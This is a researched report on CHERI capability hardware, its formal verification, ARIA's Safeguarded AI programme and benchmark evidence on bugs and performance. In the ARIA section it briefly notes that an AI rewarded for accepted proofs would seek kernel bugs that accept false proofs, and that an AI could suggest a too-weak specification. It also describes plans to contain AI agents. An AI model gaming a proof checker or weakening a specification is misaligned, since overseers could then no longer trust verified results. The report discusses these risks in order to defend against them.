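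The proof is also not independent of the designers. It is joint work by people at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. That matters less than it would for a test report, because the proof files are public and anyone can recheck them in Isabelle. A sceptical government would still have to read the theorem and the model itself to see whether they describe the right thing.

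### From the specification to the circuit

A real processor starts the next instruction while one is still waiting for memory, and an interrupt can arrive in between. A proof has to show that the circuit still produces the same results as the model, which runs one instruction at a time. In 2021, Gao and Melham presented the first extensive attempt at such a proof for a CHERI processor in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*. They translated the specification by hand. Because an instruction could fail in more than a dozen ways, they verified only the executions that succeed.

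Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, went much further, partly with DSbD money. CHERIoT-Ibex is the small core on the Sonata board. Their result is that, whatever program it runs, the circuit issues the same sequence of memory reads and writes as the specification, if both start in the same state. It also never gets stuck. The method has four steps:

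1. A new tool translates the specification into the language of the circuit design, so that the two can run side by side.
2. As each instruction leaves the execution stage, the translated specification computes what it should do. The verification code carries this answer along with the instruction and compares it with every change the circuit makes.
3. Further checks establish that nothing changes between the end of one instruction and the start of the next.
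4. A commercial program, Cadence's Jasper, proves these properties by induction over clock cycles. It shows that if they held for the last few cycles they will hold in the next one, which covers runs of any length.

The circuit sometimes clears a tag where the specification would keep it. Ploix and colleagues allow this difference because it only makes the processor stricter.

They found around 30 bugs, nearly all in the capability features, and counted four that broke the rule against widening capabilities. One was in the bounds check that runs on every load and store. The circuit subtracted the width of the access from the top of the capability's range and compared the address with the result. With a top of 0 and a width of 4, the subtraction wrapped round to 2^32 − 4, and the processor allowed accesses outside the range.

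Another bug depended on timing. When a program jumps to an address outside its code capability, the processor should raise an exception once memory responds. If an interrupt arrived first, the processor saved the capability with the bad address without checking whether it was still valid. The capability's bounds then changed, because the processor calculates them partly from the address. Ploix and colleagues doubt that ordinary testing would have found many of the bugs that, like this one, involve several instructions at once. The design was still new when they began. Its developers confirmed the bugs and had fixed or were still discussing them when the paper appeared. The researchers also found a minor flaw in the memory protection of the ordinary Ibex core, which engineers had already tested extensively.

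Several assumptions limit the result:

- Ploix and colleagues used their own modified version of Microsoft's specification.
- They left out debug mode, errors on the memory bus and some special registers, and did not prove multiplication and division correct.
- They assumed that memory responds within ten clock cycles, and that any capability loaded from memory is well formed. A faulty device that writes to memory directly, without going through the processor, could break the second assumption. An accelerator is likely to have many such devices.
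- Jasper checked the individual properties, but a written argument joins them into the statement about all runs. That argument takes for granted that circuit and specification match at the start.

There is also a gap between this work and the theorem about reachable capabilities. Nienhuis and colleagues proved the theorem for CHERI-MIPS and Bauereiss and colleagues proved it for Morello, but Ploix and colleagues checked a circuit against the specification of CHERIoT, a different instruction set. *VeriCHERI* (2024) partly fills the gap by proving a property of the CHERIoT-Ibex circuit without needing a specification. As Ploix and colleagues summarise it, if no register holds a capability for a protected region of memory, the processor issues no access to that region, and no single step can change this. *Griotte* (2026), on verified compartments, cites a further study of the core whose title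 includes the missing property, *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*.

All these proofs cover only the circuit's source code. Other tools convert that code into gates and a layout, from which a factory makes the chip. Manufacturers routinely check that the gates match the source, but no proof can rule out a defect or a deliberate alteration in a particular chip.

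### Timing

A specification without a clock can't describe how long an instruction takes, so a chip can satisfy it and still leak secrets through its timing. In the Meltdown attack of 2018, processors fetched data that a program wasn't allowed to read and then cancelled the result, but left traces that the program could detect by timing its later memory accesses.

*VeriCHERI* documents a similar leak in CHERIoT-Ibex, through which an attacker could in principle learn a little about any word in memory. Ploix and colleagues point out that their own proof could not have found it, because the circuit returns the right values at every step. CHERIoT-Ibex is a very simple processor, with no branch predictor and no cache of its own. Morello's core is far more complex and starts work early by guessing what comes next, so it has more places where such leaks could arise, and the theorem about Morello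 covers none of them. On an AI chip the obvious target would be the private signing key. The existence of the CHERIoT-Ibex leak does not establish whether an attacker could repeat it often enough to recover a whole key.

Nienhuis and colleagues raise a related problem. Specifications deliberately leave some results open to give manufacturers design freedom. A malicious manufacturer could encode secrets in those choices while still conforming to the specification. Under a treaty between states, one side could use this to build a chip that leaks secrets yet satisfies every theorem about its instruction set.

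### The firmware on top

The theorem limits what code can reach from the capabilities it starts with, so the guarantee depends on the software that assigns those capabilities. Nienhuis and colleagues proved that, if a compartment has been set up correctly, it cannot alter memory outside its own region and can leave only through approved exits. On CHERIoT, four pieces of software do this setup, and the designers assume they are free of bugs.

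Later work has moved towards these layers. In *Morello-Cerise* (2025), Hammond, Almeida and colleagues proved an encapsulation property for software components on Morello, which is relevant to calls between components. *Cerisier* (2026) presents a program logic (a set of rules for proving statements about programs) for attestation on a capability machine. In this research, "capability machine" has often meant a simplified processor, and Bauereiss and colleagues noted in 2022 that the strongest results did not yet cover full instruction sets.

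*Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) proposes proofs for a CHERIoT processor, its operating system, its loader and its updater, with the processor and its specification written in a language inside the proof assistant Rocq. Vijayaraghavan presents the result, a cheap trusted execution environment, as a goal rather than a finished system.

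### Hijacked firmware and wrong counts

The proofs give substantial assurance against remote attackers on the first of the five conditions, that nobody can hijack the firmware. A bug in the message parser may still let an attacker run their own instructions there, but no sequence of instructions can reach the total or the signing key, provided the circuit and set-up code are correct and there is no usable timing leak. For CHERIoT-Ibex, the evidence that the circuit is correct is strong, but the evidence for the set-up code is still limited to review and testing. The chip's owner has more options than a remote attacker, such as turning on the debugger, which the Morello theorem assumes is off.

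The proofs contribute less to the third condition, that firmware and circuit do what their specification requires. Ploix and colleagues show that a processor carries out its instructions as specified, but a verified processor would still correctly execute a program whose counter wrongly returns to zero. Someone would also have to prove that the counting program is correct, and so is the circuit that reports operations from the accelerator's arithmetic units. None of this work does either. Processor proofs would still be useful, because a proof about firmware has to start from an exact account of what each instruction does, and the Morello and CHERIoT models provide one.

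An outsider could repeat some of the checking. The verification code for CHERIoT-Ibex is open source, although running it as published requires Jasper, and Ploix and colleagues hope that their fast proofs will also work in free tools. The greater obstacle is the work of producing such proofs. The main Morello proof took two specialists well over a year, and each new accelerator would have its own firmware and counting circuits to verify. ARIA hopes that AI can do much of that work.

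## ARIA's attempt to prove firmware and hardware correct with AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to have AI do most of the work of proving firmware and circuits correct. It started in mid-2024 with a different aim and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### The original plan

In the first version of its plan, published in early 2024, ARIA wanted to show that the most capable AI models could safely help run things like electricity grids and clinical trials. The AI would work behind a "gatekeeper", which needed three things: a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that the AI's proposed controller meets the specification in the modelled world. A typical specification would limit how much likelier the controller makes a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. If π is the controller, M the model and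 ε the extra risk people will accept, this can be written as

P(harm | π, M) − P(harm | no action, M) ≤ ε.

The gatekeeper would block any controller without a valid proof. ARIA hoped that working examples would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only with this kind of check.

The money went to four kinds of work. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory of modelling, mostly at universities. ARIA (2025) set aside £14.2 million for software to store and check proofs, and for its user interfaces. Another £18 million was to go to a single non-profit organisation that would adapt frontier AI models to the task, and ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams grants to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for it. Nine British teams worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first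 AI* (2025). One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

### Why ARIA changed course

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part and moved the money to the proof tools. General-purpose models were improving so fast that ARIA saw more value in building better tools for future models than in training a specialised one. It also dropped a planned second round of applications in fields such as energy, although the nine existing teams could finish. That round had rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer channel like the gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that this hypothesis had turned out to be false.

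The second thesis, from May 2026, adds that ARIA had come to think international agreement on gatekeepers was unlikely to arrive in time, so it chose to strengthen society's defences instead. David Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Moving the £18 million did the programme little harm, because better general models make proof tools more useful. Giving up the gatekeeper was a larger loss, because a gatekeeper would have restricted what a powerful AI could do, whereas secure software only limits the damage when someone misuses an AI or the AI misbehaves. But the change brought the programme closer to the needs of AI chips, which depend on correct firmware and circuits.

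### From a specification to an accepted proof

Suppose engineers want to prove that a chip's firmware counts operations correctly. The part to verify is a short routine that adds the size n of each finished job to a running total. The work has four steps:

1. People supply an exact account of what each operation of the programming language or processor does. For many processors, ARIA points out, this exists only in prose manuals of hundreds of pages, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations disagree. Morello and CHERIoT are exceptions, because researchers have written mathematical models of both.
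2. People write the specification, here "the new total equals the old total plus n", and list their assumptions.
3. AI agents write the program and search for a proof, which is a chain of small steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. An agent proposes some steps, learns which of them fail, and tries again. Many agents can try different routes at once.
4. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

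The kernel checks every proof by the same rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A bad guess wastes computing time but can't produce a false theorem. ARIA therefore thinks the method can use AI systems that are clever but unreliable.

Existing proof software was built for people, who write proofs as text files and wait for the software to respond. ARIA's tool builders are working towards a database in which an agent can store a theorem only with a proof that passes checking. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results with the others' later. Firmware mostly needs ordinary proofs, but the programme also covers physical systems such as power grids. For these, an AI can be trained to find a certificate, such as a quantity that provably falls at every step until the system settles.

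This approach depends on the kernel being correct. An AI trained with a reward for each proof the kernel accepts will tend to find any bug that makes the kernel accept a false one. ARIA therefore suggested a verified kernel as a possible project. A verified kernel called Candle already exists, but its logic is simpler than that of Lean, a popular proof system.

### Why a wrong specification passes

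The kernel establishes that the program meets the specification. It has no information about what the engineers actually wanted.

Suppose the routine keeps its total in a 32-bit register, which returns to zero at 4,294,967,296. If the total is 4,294,967,000 and a job adds 1,000 operations, the register ends up at 704. The specification is

total′ = total + n.

If the engineer declared these quantities as ordinary whole numbers, the routine does not meet the specification, so no proof exists and the agents must change the program. But if she declared them as 32-bit machine numbers, the plus sign means machine addition, which returns to zero in the same way. The formula looks identical, but the routine now meets it. The kernel accepts the proof, even though the chip omits 4.3 billion operations from its count each time the register overflows.

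A 64-bit register only delays overflow. An agent can prove that the total is right as long as it stays below 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, a speed that data-centre GPUs already reach, passes this limit in about five hours, and a large training run takes weeks or months. The theorem is true, but its assumption fails on the first day, and someone who reads only the conclusion will not notice.

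In this example the mistake is in a single line. Real firmware needs long specifications covering messages, keys, errors and interrupts, and any clause could contain a similar mistake. ARIA expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust in the results will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to read. It funds interfaces that would help those readers by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

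AI will probably help write specifications too, and the kernel offers no protection against a bad one. An AI could suggest a specification that is too weak, by accident or otherwise, and then produce a valid proof that the firmware or hardware meets it. ARIA intends its approach to work without blind trust in AI, but it lists as an open question how much the gains will depend on the models being reliable and aligned with their users' aims.

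Someone who did not do the verification also needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in front of them. On an AI chip, attestation would have to provide that reason by showing that the hash the chip signs matches the exact firmware the theorem describes. A company may refuse to show its firmware to a rival's inspectors. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can in principle convince an inspector that a valid proof exists without revealing the program, but ARIA says that adapting such methods to this purpose needs more work.

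### seL4, HACMS and the price of proof

Much of the evidence that verified software can withstand real attackers predates the current generation of AI. DARPA's HACMS programme put verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. ARIA reports that the components held up under sustained attack by a red team, a group of security specialists hired to break in. One component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Like CHERI, seL4 uses capabilities, but it implements them in software.

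A red team may find attacks that a proof misses, because attackers aren't limited to what the specification covers. But a failed attack shows only what one team could do in the time it had. ARIA is also not a neutral judge of HACMS, since its current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, is the first author of the account of HACMS that ARIA cites.

The drawback of formal verification was the labour it took. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate, one person verifies about 340 lines a year, so the 4,700 lines of the scheduler and memory allocator in CHERIoT's operating system would take about 14 person-years. This estimate is crude, because part of the effort on seL4 went into methods that later projects can reuse,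 and small programs tend to take less work per line than large ones. Still, the amount of labour explains why hardly any firmware comes with a proof.

### What AI has shown so far

The main measurement ARIA cites for AI-written proofs is a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications. For each one, a general-purpose model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver does much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which requires more detailed proofs.

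These rates are probably out of date, because models have improved a good deal since then. The larger limitation is that the benchmark supplied the specification for every task, so it doesn't test specification writing, which ARIA expects to become the bottleneck. It also doesn't show how well the method works on a large system whose parts depend on one another.

As further evidence, ARIA claims that AI agents now write more code in an hour than a team of programmers once did in months. Its example is Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This is impressive but falls somewhat short of the claim, and it did not involve proving the code correct.

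AI's record in finding bugs is more striking. ARIA cites Anthropic's reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Many people had examined both programs for years. If AI makes such searches cheap, attackers will find the remaining bugs in less well-tested software, which probably includes accelerator firmware.

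ARIA argues that defenders can still win. An attacker needs to find only one way in, but a program has none if its every behaviour provably stays within its specification. The argument applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a machine, which it estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It excludes deception of staff, wrong settings, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels. Even for pure cyber attacks, ARIA concedes that a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in practice. This is why a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex did not rule out its timing leak.

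In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article about the programme, ARIA leaves open whether the methods are ready for an effort as large as the Y2K repairs, when companies and governments fixed computers worldwide before the year 2000.

### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. "Blue teams" would build and verify software components usable in practice, with AI central to the work. Each team would get about £2.5–3.5 million for 10 to 15 months. One independent red team, paid £2–3 million, would attack everything they produced.

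The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and verifying it against a declared specification and threat model. The red team, which can watch during this phase, then attacks the component for a week and reports what it tried and whether it worked. In the last week, the blue team reviews the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. Blue teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect the claims, but they may keep ownership of the software.

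ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Four people working for six weeks put in less than half a person-year, enough to verify about 160 lines at seL4's rate. To finish a 3,000-line component in one cycle, a team therefore needs AI to speed up the work about twentyfold, unless it picks an easier kind of property than seL4's. ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September, which put the first red-team week in the middle of October.

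By mid-October 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects with combined funding of £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. ARIA's overview gives two examples of their subjects, containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices, but no project titles or breakdown of the money. The Android work could concern anything from the core of the operating system to a library that apps use.

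One of the call's suggested targets for containing an AI agent is a system that forces every output of an AI model, including any command it sends to other software, through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that each check makes the right decision. Another target is a system in which each agent runs in its own compartment and holds unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network connections it may use. An agent that an attacker has taken over could then do only what its tokens allow. This applies the idea behind CHERI's capabilities to an agent's tools instead of a program's memory, and it does not need a CHERI processor.

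Guaranteeing that no path bypasses the checks would also be valuable on an AI chip, because a count of the chip's operations is unreliable if some jobs can reach the arithmetic units without passing the counter. A team that proves this for an AI model's outputs would be working on a similar problem, but ARIA does not suggest applying the work to chips, and a proof for a chip would also have to cover its circuits.

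ARIA opened a rolling call for more teams on 4 September 2026, again offering £2.5–3.5 million per blue team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. The first cut-off was 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through the call and may fund none in a given round.

### How much of the work is on hardware

When ARIA announced the change of direction, it expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its May 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus and includes code verified against models of hardware among the things to attempt as the tools mature. An appendix lists examples of what the methods might one day cover, including processors, circuit designs checked against their specifications, firmware checked against a model of the hardware, and the firmware of power electronics.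 Being listed there does not mean that ARIA had awarded a contract for the work.

The call is narrower still, since it asks for software components. In it, ARIA says that proofs should eventually reach down to circuits, because an attacker can work at any layer below the lowest verified one. Firmware could already qualify, because ARIA's suitable targets include the chain of programs that starts a machine and attests to its software. ARIA also wants to protect the systems that run AI models, so that nobody can steal or alter a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or read another customer's data. But none of the call's six worked examples is firmware or a circuit. They are control software for a private network, two servers for secure connections, the proof-checking kernel and the two systems for containing AI.

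The theory work does not fill the gap either. None of its 22 projects has a title about hardware or firmware, and by August 2026 ARIA had marked seven of them as closed.

ARIA describes the remaining eight projects, which are on cybersecurity, as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for "production-grade software and hardware", so one or more may well include hardware. But its overview identifies no project on a processor, firmware or an AI accelerator. There is firm evidence for one project on containing AI agents and one on Android. The amount going to hardware could be anything from nothing to several million pounds.

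Even a generous share would address only part of what an AI chip needs. Verified firmware would help with two of the five conditions, that nobody can hijack the firmware and that the design meets its specification. The call excludes physical side channels and supply-chain tampering, which are among the best options for an owner who wants his own chip to report false information. ARIA funds work on tamper-resistant hardware separately, through its Scaling Trust programme.

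## What tests on CHERI hardware found about bugs, speed and code changes

A proof that CHERI's rules hold does not show how many real bugs those rules stop, how much they slow a machine down, or how much existing code has to change. Most of the evidence on bugs comes from researchers reading old vulnerability reports and judging whether CHERI would have blocked each one. The evidence on speed and code changes comes from recompiling real programs and running them, mostly on Morello boards.

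### Bugs stopped

Official documents about CHERI use two percentages near 70, which are easy to confuse. Microsoft and Google each count about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in their software as memory-safety bugs. Separately, some studies estimate that CHERI would stop around 70% of memory-safety bugs. If both figures are 70%, CHERI would stop about half of all vulnerabilities (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

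In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed on paper all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) breaks the estimate down. Bounds on individual objects, together with existing defences, would have stopped about 43%, and revoking pointers to freed heap memory would have raised this to almost 70%.

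These are probably shares of the memory-safety bugs only, although the 2022 article presents them as shares of all the vulnerabilities submitted that year. If they were shares of all vulnerabilities, CHERI would have had to stop practically every memory-safety bug, but Microsoft's researchers had already found several kinds that it lets through. If they are shares of memory-safety bugs only, bounds alone would have stopped about 30% of everything reported to Microsoft in 2019 (0.43 × 0.7).

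The Microsoft team also attacked CHERI in an emulator. Joly and Amar (2021), in a talk also titled *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, described two attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine. One used a real bug that made the engine treat one type of object as another, so that it read past the end of the smaller object. CHERI should have caught the read, but the engine's memory allocator had given objects capabilities covering 16 KB instead of their exact size. A development version of the engine later corrected this.

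For the other attack, Joly and Amar deliberately added a use-after-free bug on the stack. They read valid capabilities off the stack and followed them to a table of pointers to library functions. Then they made the program use a fake table filled with genuine capabilities, which let them run a system command. They never forged a capability, so the attack does not contradict the theorem about reachable capabilities. But they judged such attacks significantly harder than on an ordinary machine.

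Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) did a similar DSbD-funded study of desktop software, *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*. They adapted part of the X11, Qt and KDE software, which draws windows and runs applications, to CHERI and reviewed five years of past security problems. According to their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of the advisories and patches. The share was highest in the lower layers, at 90% for X11 and 100% for supporting libraries such as giflib, and was 43% for KDE.

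This 73.8% is a share of all security problems and includes those that better compartments would contain, so it is not an estimate of c. The team only sketched the compartments on a whiteboard. It also had to reconstruct what would count as an attack on each program, since few open-source projects define this. Watson is one of CHERI's designers, and he and Laurie led the company that did the study, so a sceptic would want someone else to judge the same problems.

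UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that recompiling millions of lines of code has shown that CHERI could have prevented 100% of memory-safety vulnerabilities, which it says are 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. This claim is in the introduction. The first of the document's numbered claims repeats the 100% but then gives a range of 70% to 100%, depending on the software. By those figures, CHERI would stop between 49% and 70% of all reported vulnerabilities. Recompiling a program cannot show which past bugs CHERI would have stopped, because somebody still has to assess each bug or rerun the faulty version. UKRI describes no sample or method for the 100%, but links to an overview by Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped to develop CHERI.

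Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found lower shares in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*. They analysed 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people reading each one. They found that CHERI would block 267 of them (61%) with kernel revocation and 154 (35%) without it. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, has revocation for ordinary programs but not for its kernel, so the 35% figure applies for now. Kernels allocate and release memory constantly, for example for every network packet, and Li and colleagues are unsure whether revocation can be made fast enough there.

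Even the 35% may overstate CHERI's benefit. It consists of 94 accesses outside an object's bounds and 60 uses of invalid pointers, most commonly the null pointer that a failed function returns. An ordinary kernel usually crashes at such a pointer too, so CHERI adds less in these cases. Without the 60 invalid-pointer cases, the share would be 21%.

The kernel study's results are more encouraging for bugs like the one in the 80-byte message example. Li and colleagues classify failures to check outside input as a separate cause and count 83 cases, of which CHERI would block 69 with revocation and 67 without. It would block none of the 20 cases caused by a missing or wrong permission check. An update routine on an AI chip that did not verify the manufacturer's signature would have this second kind of bug.

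The memory-safety share m also varies. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort some 88,000 bug reports and vulnerability records from seven database systems. It classed 7.8% of them, and 92 of the 1,448 official vulnerability records (6.4%), as memory-safety problems. The researchers call these rough estimates because they did not check the model's answers against a verified sample and MySQL's developers hide sensitive reports. Still, both figures are far below 70%. The researchers also report that Android's memory-safety share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google deployed a series of defences. If accelerator firmware has a different share, the benefit of CHERI changes in proportion.

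Meignan--Masson and colleagues also wrote a small test program for each class of memory bug and ran it 200 times on a Morello board. CHERI caught every access outside an object's bounds, whether on the heap, on the stack or in a global variable. It did not catch reads of uninitialised memory. Catching use-after-free errors requires revocation, which Morello Linux lacks. The Morello Project's *How Morello prevents buffer overreads* demonstrates bounds checking on a real flaw from 2018 in libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. These tests confirm that the mechanism works on bugs it was designed for, but they don't measure how common such bugs are.

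### Speed and memory on Morello

Microsoft wrote in 2022 that security technologies rarely spread if they slow a machine by more than 5%, and almost never if they slow it by more than 10%. Tests of CHERI on Morello have often found slowdowns much larger than that, but papers on other tools still credit CHERI with staying under 10%. For example, *MallocSan* (2026), which describes a software method for catching memory errors, cites earlier work for a "single-digit percentage" slowdown.

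Researchers usually compile a program twice, once with ordinary pointers and once with every pointer as a capability, and run both versions on the same board. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) did this with seven small C programs and found far greater differences between the versions than the researchers expected. In *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023), a Python interpreter took 1.4 to 2.0 times as long with capabilities, even after the researchers had removed some causes of delay. Some of the interpreter's settings, such as the size of its memory blocks, suited 8-byte pointers and worked badly with 16-byte ones.

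In the Python tests, the capability version executed between 6.6% and 32% more instructions but took at least 40% longer, so the average instruction must have taken longer in every benchmark. The researchers patched the compiled program to remove inefficient code and concluded that the compiler was responsible for a significant part of the slowdown. They expected better hardware to reduce the rest.

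In 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared CHERI with memory tagging, a weaker protection already in commercial chips, on six database systems. They ran the CHERI versions on Morello and the tagged versions on a commercial Ampere server, and compared each with an unprotected version on the same machine. The table gives the average slowdowns and the number of lines of code they added or removed.

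| System | Lines of code | Slowdown, CHERI | Slowdown, tagging | Lines changed, CHERI | Lines changed, tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 5% | 1% | 173 | 83 |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 53% | 7% | 21 | 25 |
| SQLite | 404,000 | within measurement error | within measurement error | 38 | 18 |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | negligible | 9–14% | 65 | 65 |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | ran simple queries only | up to 5% | none given | 235 |
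| MySQL | 4,070,000 | could not port | up to 6% | none | 61 |

The paper summarises CHERI's performance loss for complete systems as 20–60%, particularly for key-value stores that write a lot of data. In the table, only LevelDB's average loss falls in that range. The other three systems that fully ran under CHERI lost 5% or less on average. Some tests of individual data structures showed much larger losses. Inserting items into one kind of search tree took three times as long with capabilities. A queue shared by several threads took up to 9.6 times as long, because each step needs an uninterruptible update of a capability in memory, which Morello does slowly. A complete database also parses queries, writes logs and does other work that uses few pointers, so these slowdowns add little to its total running time.

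LevelDB is slow on CHERI because it keeps recent data in a structure made almost entirely of pointers. SQLite and LadyBugDB mostly find their data through integers, which are the same size with or without CHERI. A program that counts an accelerator's operations would be more like SQLite, because it mainly adds numbers. Software that manages long lists of jobs could be more like LevelDB.

### How much of the loss is Morello's fault

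Arm built Morello on a limited budget and schedule by modifying an existing processor. The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* reports that Arm did not widen the memory buses to match the size of a capability, and that the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses where a program will go next, cannot predict bounds. A jump into code with different bounds can therefore make the processor wait. Microsoft accordingly treated Morello's results as an upper limit on how much CHERI would slow a server processor. The CHERI Alliance exists to promote the technology and has an interest in this explanation, but independent measurements support part of it.

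Meignan--Masson and colleagues timed individual instructions on the Morello board. It loads a capability as quickly as an ordinary 64-bit number, but stores capabilities at half the rate. A processor with wider paths to memory could avoid the slower stores, but capabilities would take up extra space in any design. Caches hold half as many capabilities as ordinary pointers, so a program that follows long chains of pointers waits for main memory more often.

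None of these tests gives a reliable figure for CHERI's effect on speed in a purpose-built chip. The database tests combine the effects of the processor, the compiler and the software library, and the Python study isolated only part of the compiler's effect. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport: Implementing CHERI in gem5*, describe CHERI's performance impact as "understudied" because researchers lacked a simulator detailed enough to test different designs. Their simulator starts CheriBSD and runs programs, so engineers could use it to estimate, for example, how much time a wider memory bus saves.

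Revocation adds to the slowdown from bounds checking. *PICASSO* (2026) measured the added slowdown with SPEC CPU 2006, a standard set of processor tests, on CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that runs on an FPGA. CheriBSD's current revocation method lengthened run time by 11% on average, which alone would exceed Microsoft's 10% limit. A new method reduced the increase to 5%. Microsoft compares Toooba to a mid-1990s processor, so the percentages might differ on a fast chip.

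Capabilities also take more memory. In the database tests, peak memory use rose by up to 66% for Redis and LevelDB, while SQLite and LadyBugDB needed hardly any more. On a server with plenty of memory this mainly adds cost, but a controller with 256 KB could run out.

UKRI's claim that CHERI allows solutions "an order of magnitude faster" than existing ones is about isolating parts of a program from each other. Ordinary computers do this by running the parts as separate processes and copying data between them. CHERI could well be faster at this and still be slower than an ordinary processor on a program that needs no isolation.

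### Microcontrollers

Morello's results do not transfer directly to the small processors that run firmware. Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes microcontrollers as simple processors that execute instructions in order and have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory close by. They don't have Morello's large caches, so they largely avoid the extra cache misses that slow it down. But a CHERIoT capability takes 64 bits, while an ordinary pointer takes 32, so a processor with a 32-bit path to memory needs two transfers to load a capability. This matters more for a message parser, which handles many pointers, than for a loop that adds up operation counts, which handles few.

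The effect on chip area is clearer. According to lowRISC's gate counts, CHERIoT makes the small Ibex core 58% larger than with no memory protection, but only 11% larger than with a conventional memory protection unit. On an AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, a few dozen such controllers would take up a negligible part of the chip.

According to the page on *PoisonCap* (2026), extra hardware for catching use-after-free errors increased the logic of CHERI-Toooba, a larger core, by 1.1% and its registers by 2.2%. These increases are relative to a core that already had CHERI, so they exclude the area that CHERI itself adds.

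### Changing existing code

Most code needs only recompiling. Watson, Laurie and Richardson changed about 0.26 lines per thousand in a code base of 6 million lines, and the whole study took three staff-months. The database ports needed between 0.1 and 0.6 changed lines per thousand. UKRI reports that changes range from less than 1 line per thousand to 10–20 lines per thousand, and says one small university team adapted more than 150 million lines.

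Operating systems take more work because they handle addresses directly. Li and colleagues counted 16,850 lines added or removed to make CheriBSD's kernel itself use capabilities throughout, most of them over about seven months from late 2020. Revocation for ordinary programs took another 10,283 lines. Most device drivers needed only a few changes, and a large file system needed about 500 lines.

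The lines that do need changing tend to cause the same problems:

- Code stores a pointer in an ordinary 64-bit integer, which loses the tag and the bounds. DuckDB also assumed in five places that a pointer takes 8 bytes.
- Code packs pointers tightly, but capabilities must start at multiples of 16 bytes.
- Code deliberately reaches from one object into the next. Redis did this by writing over all its command-line arguments through a pointer to the first.
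- A library that the program depends on has no CHERI version. MySQL could not run because Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no version of OpenSSL, its encryption library, that uses capabilities throughout.

OpenSSL's case shows that the number of lines changed per thousand can understate the difficulty. An engineer can recompile a program only after every library it uses supports capabilities, so one unsupported library can stop the whole project. Meignan--Masson and colleagues also could not get C++ error handling to work in their capability builds, and they give an example of the compiler generating wrong code when comparing two capabilities with the same address.

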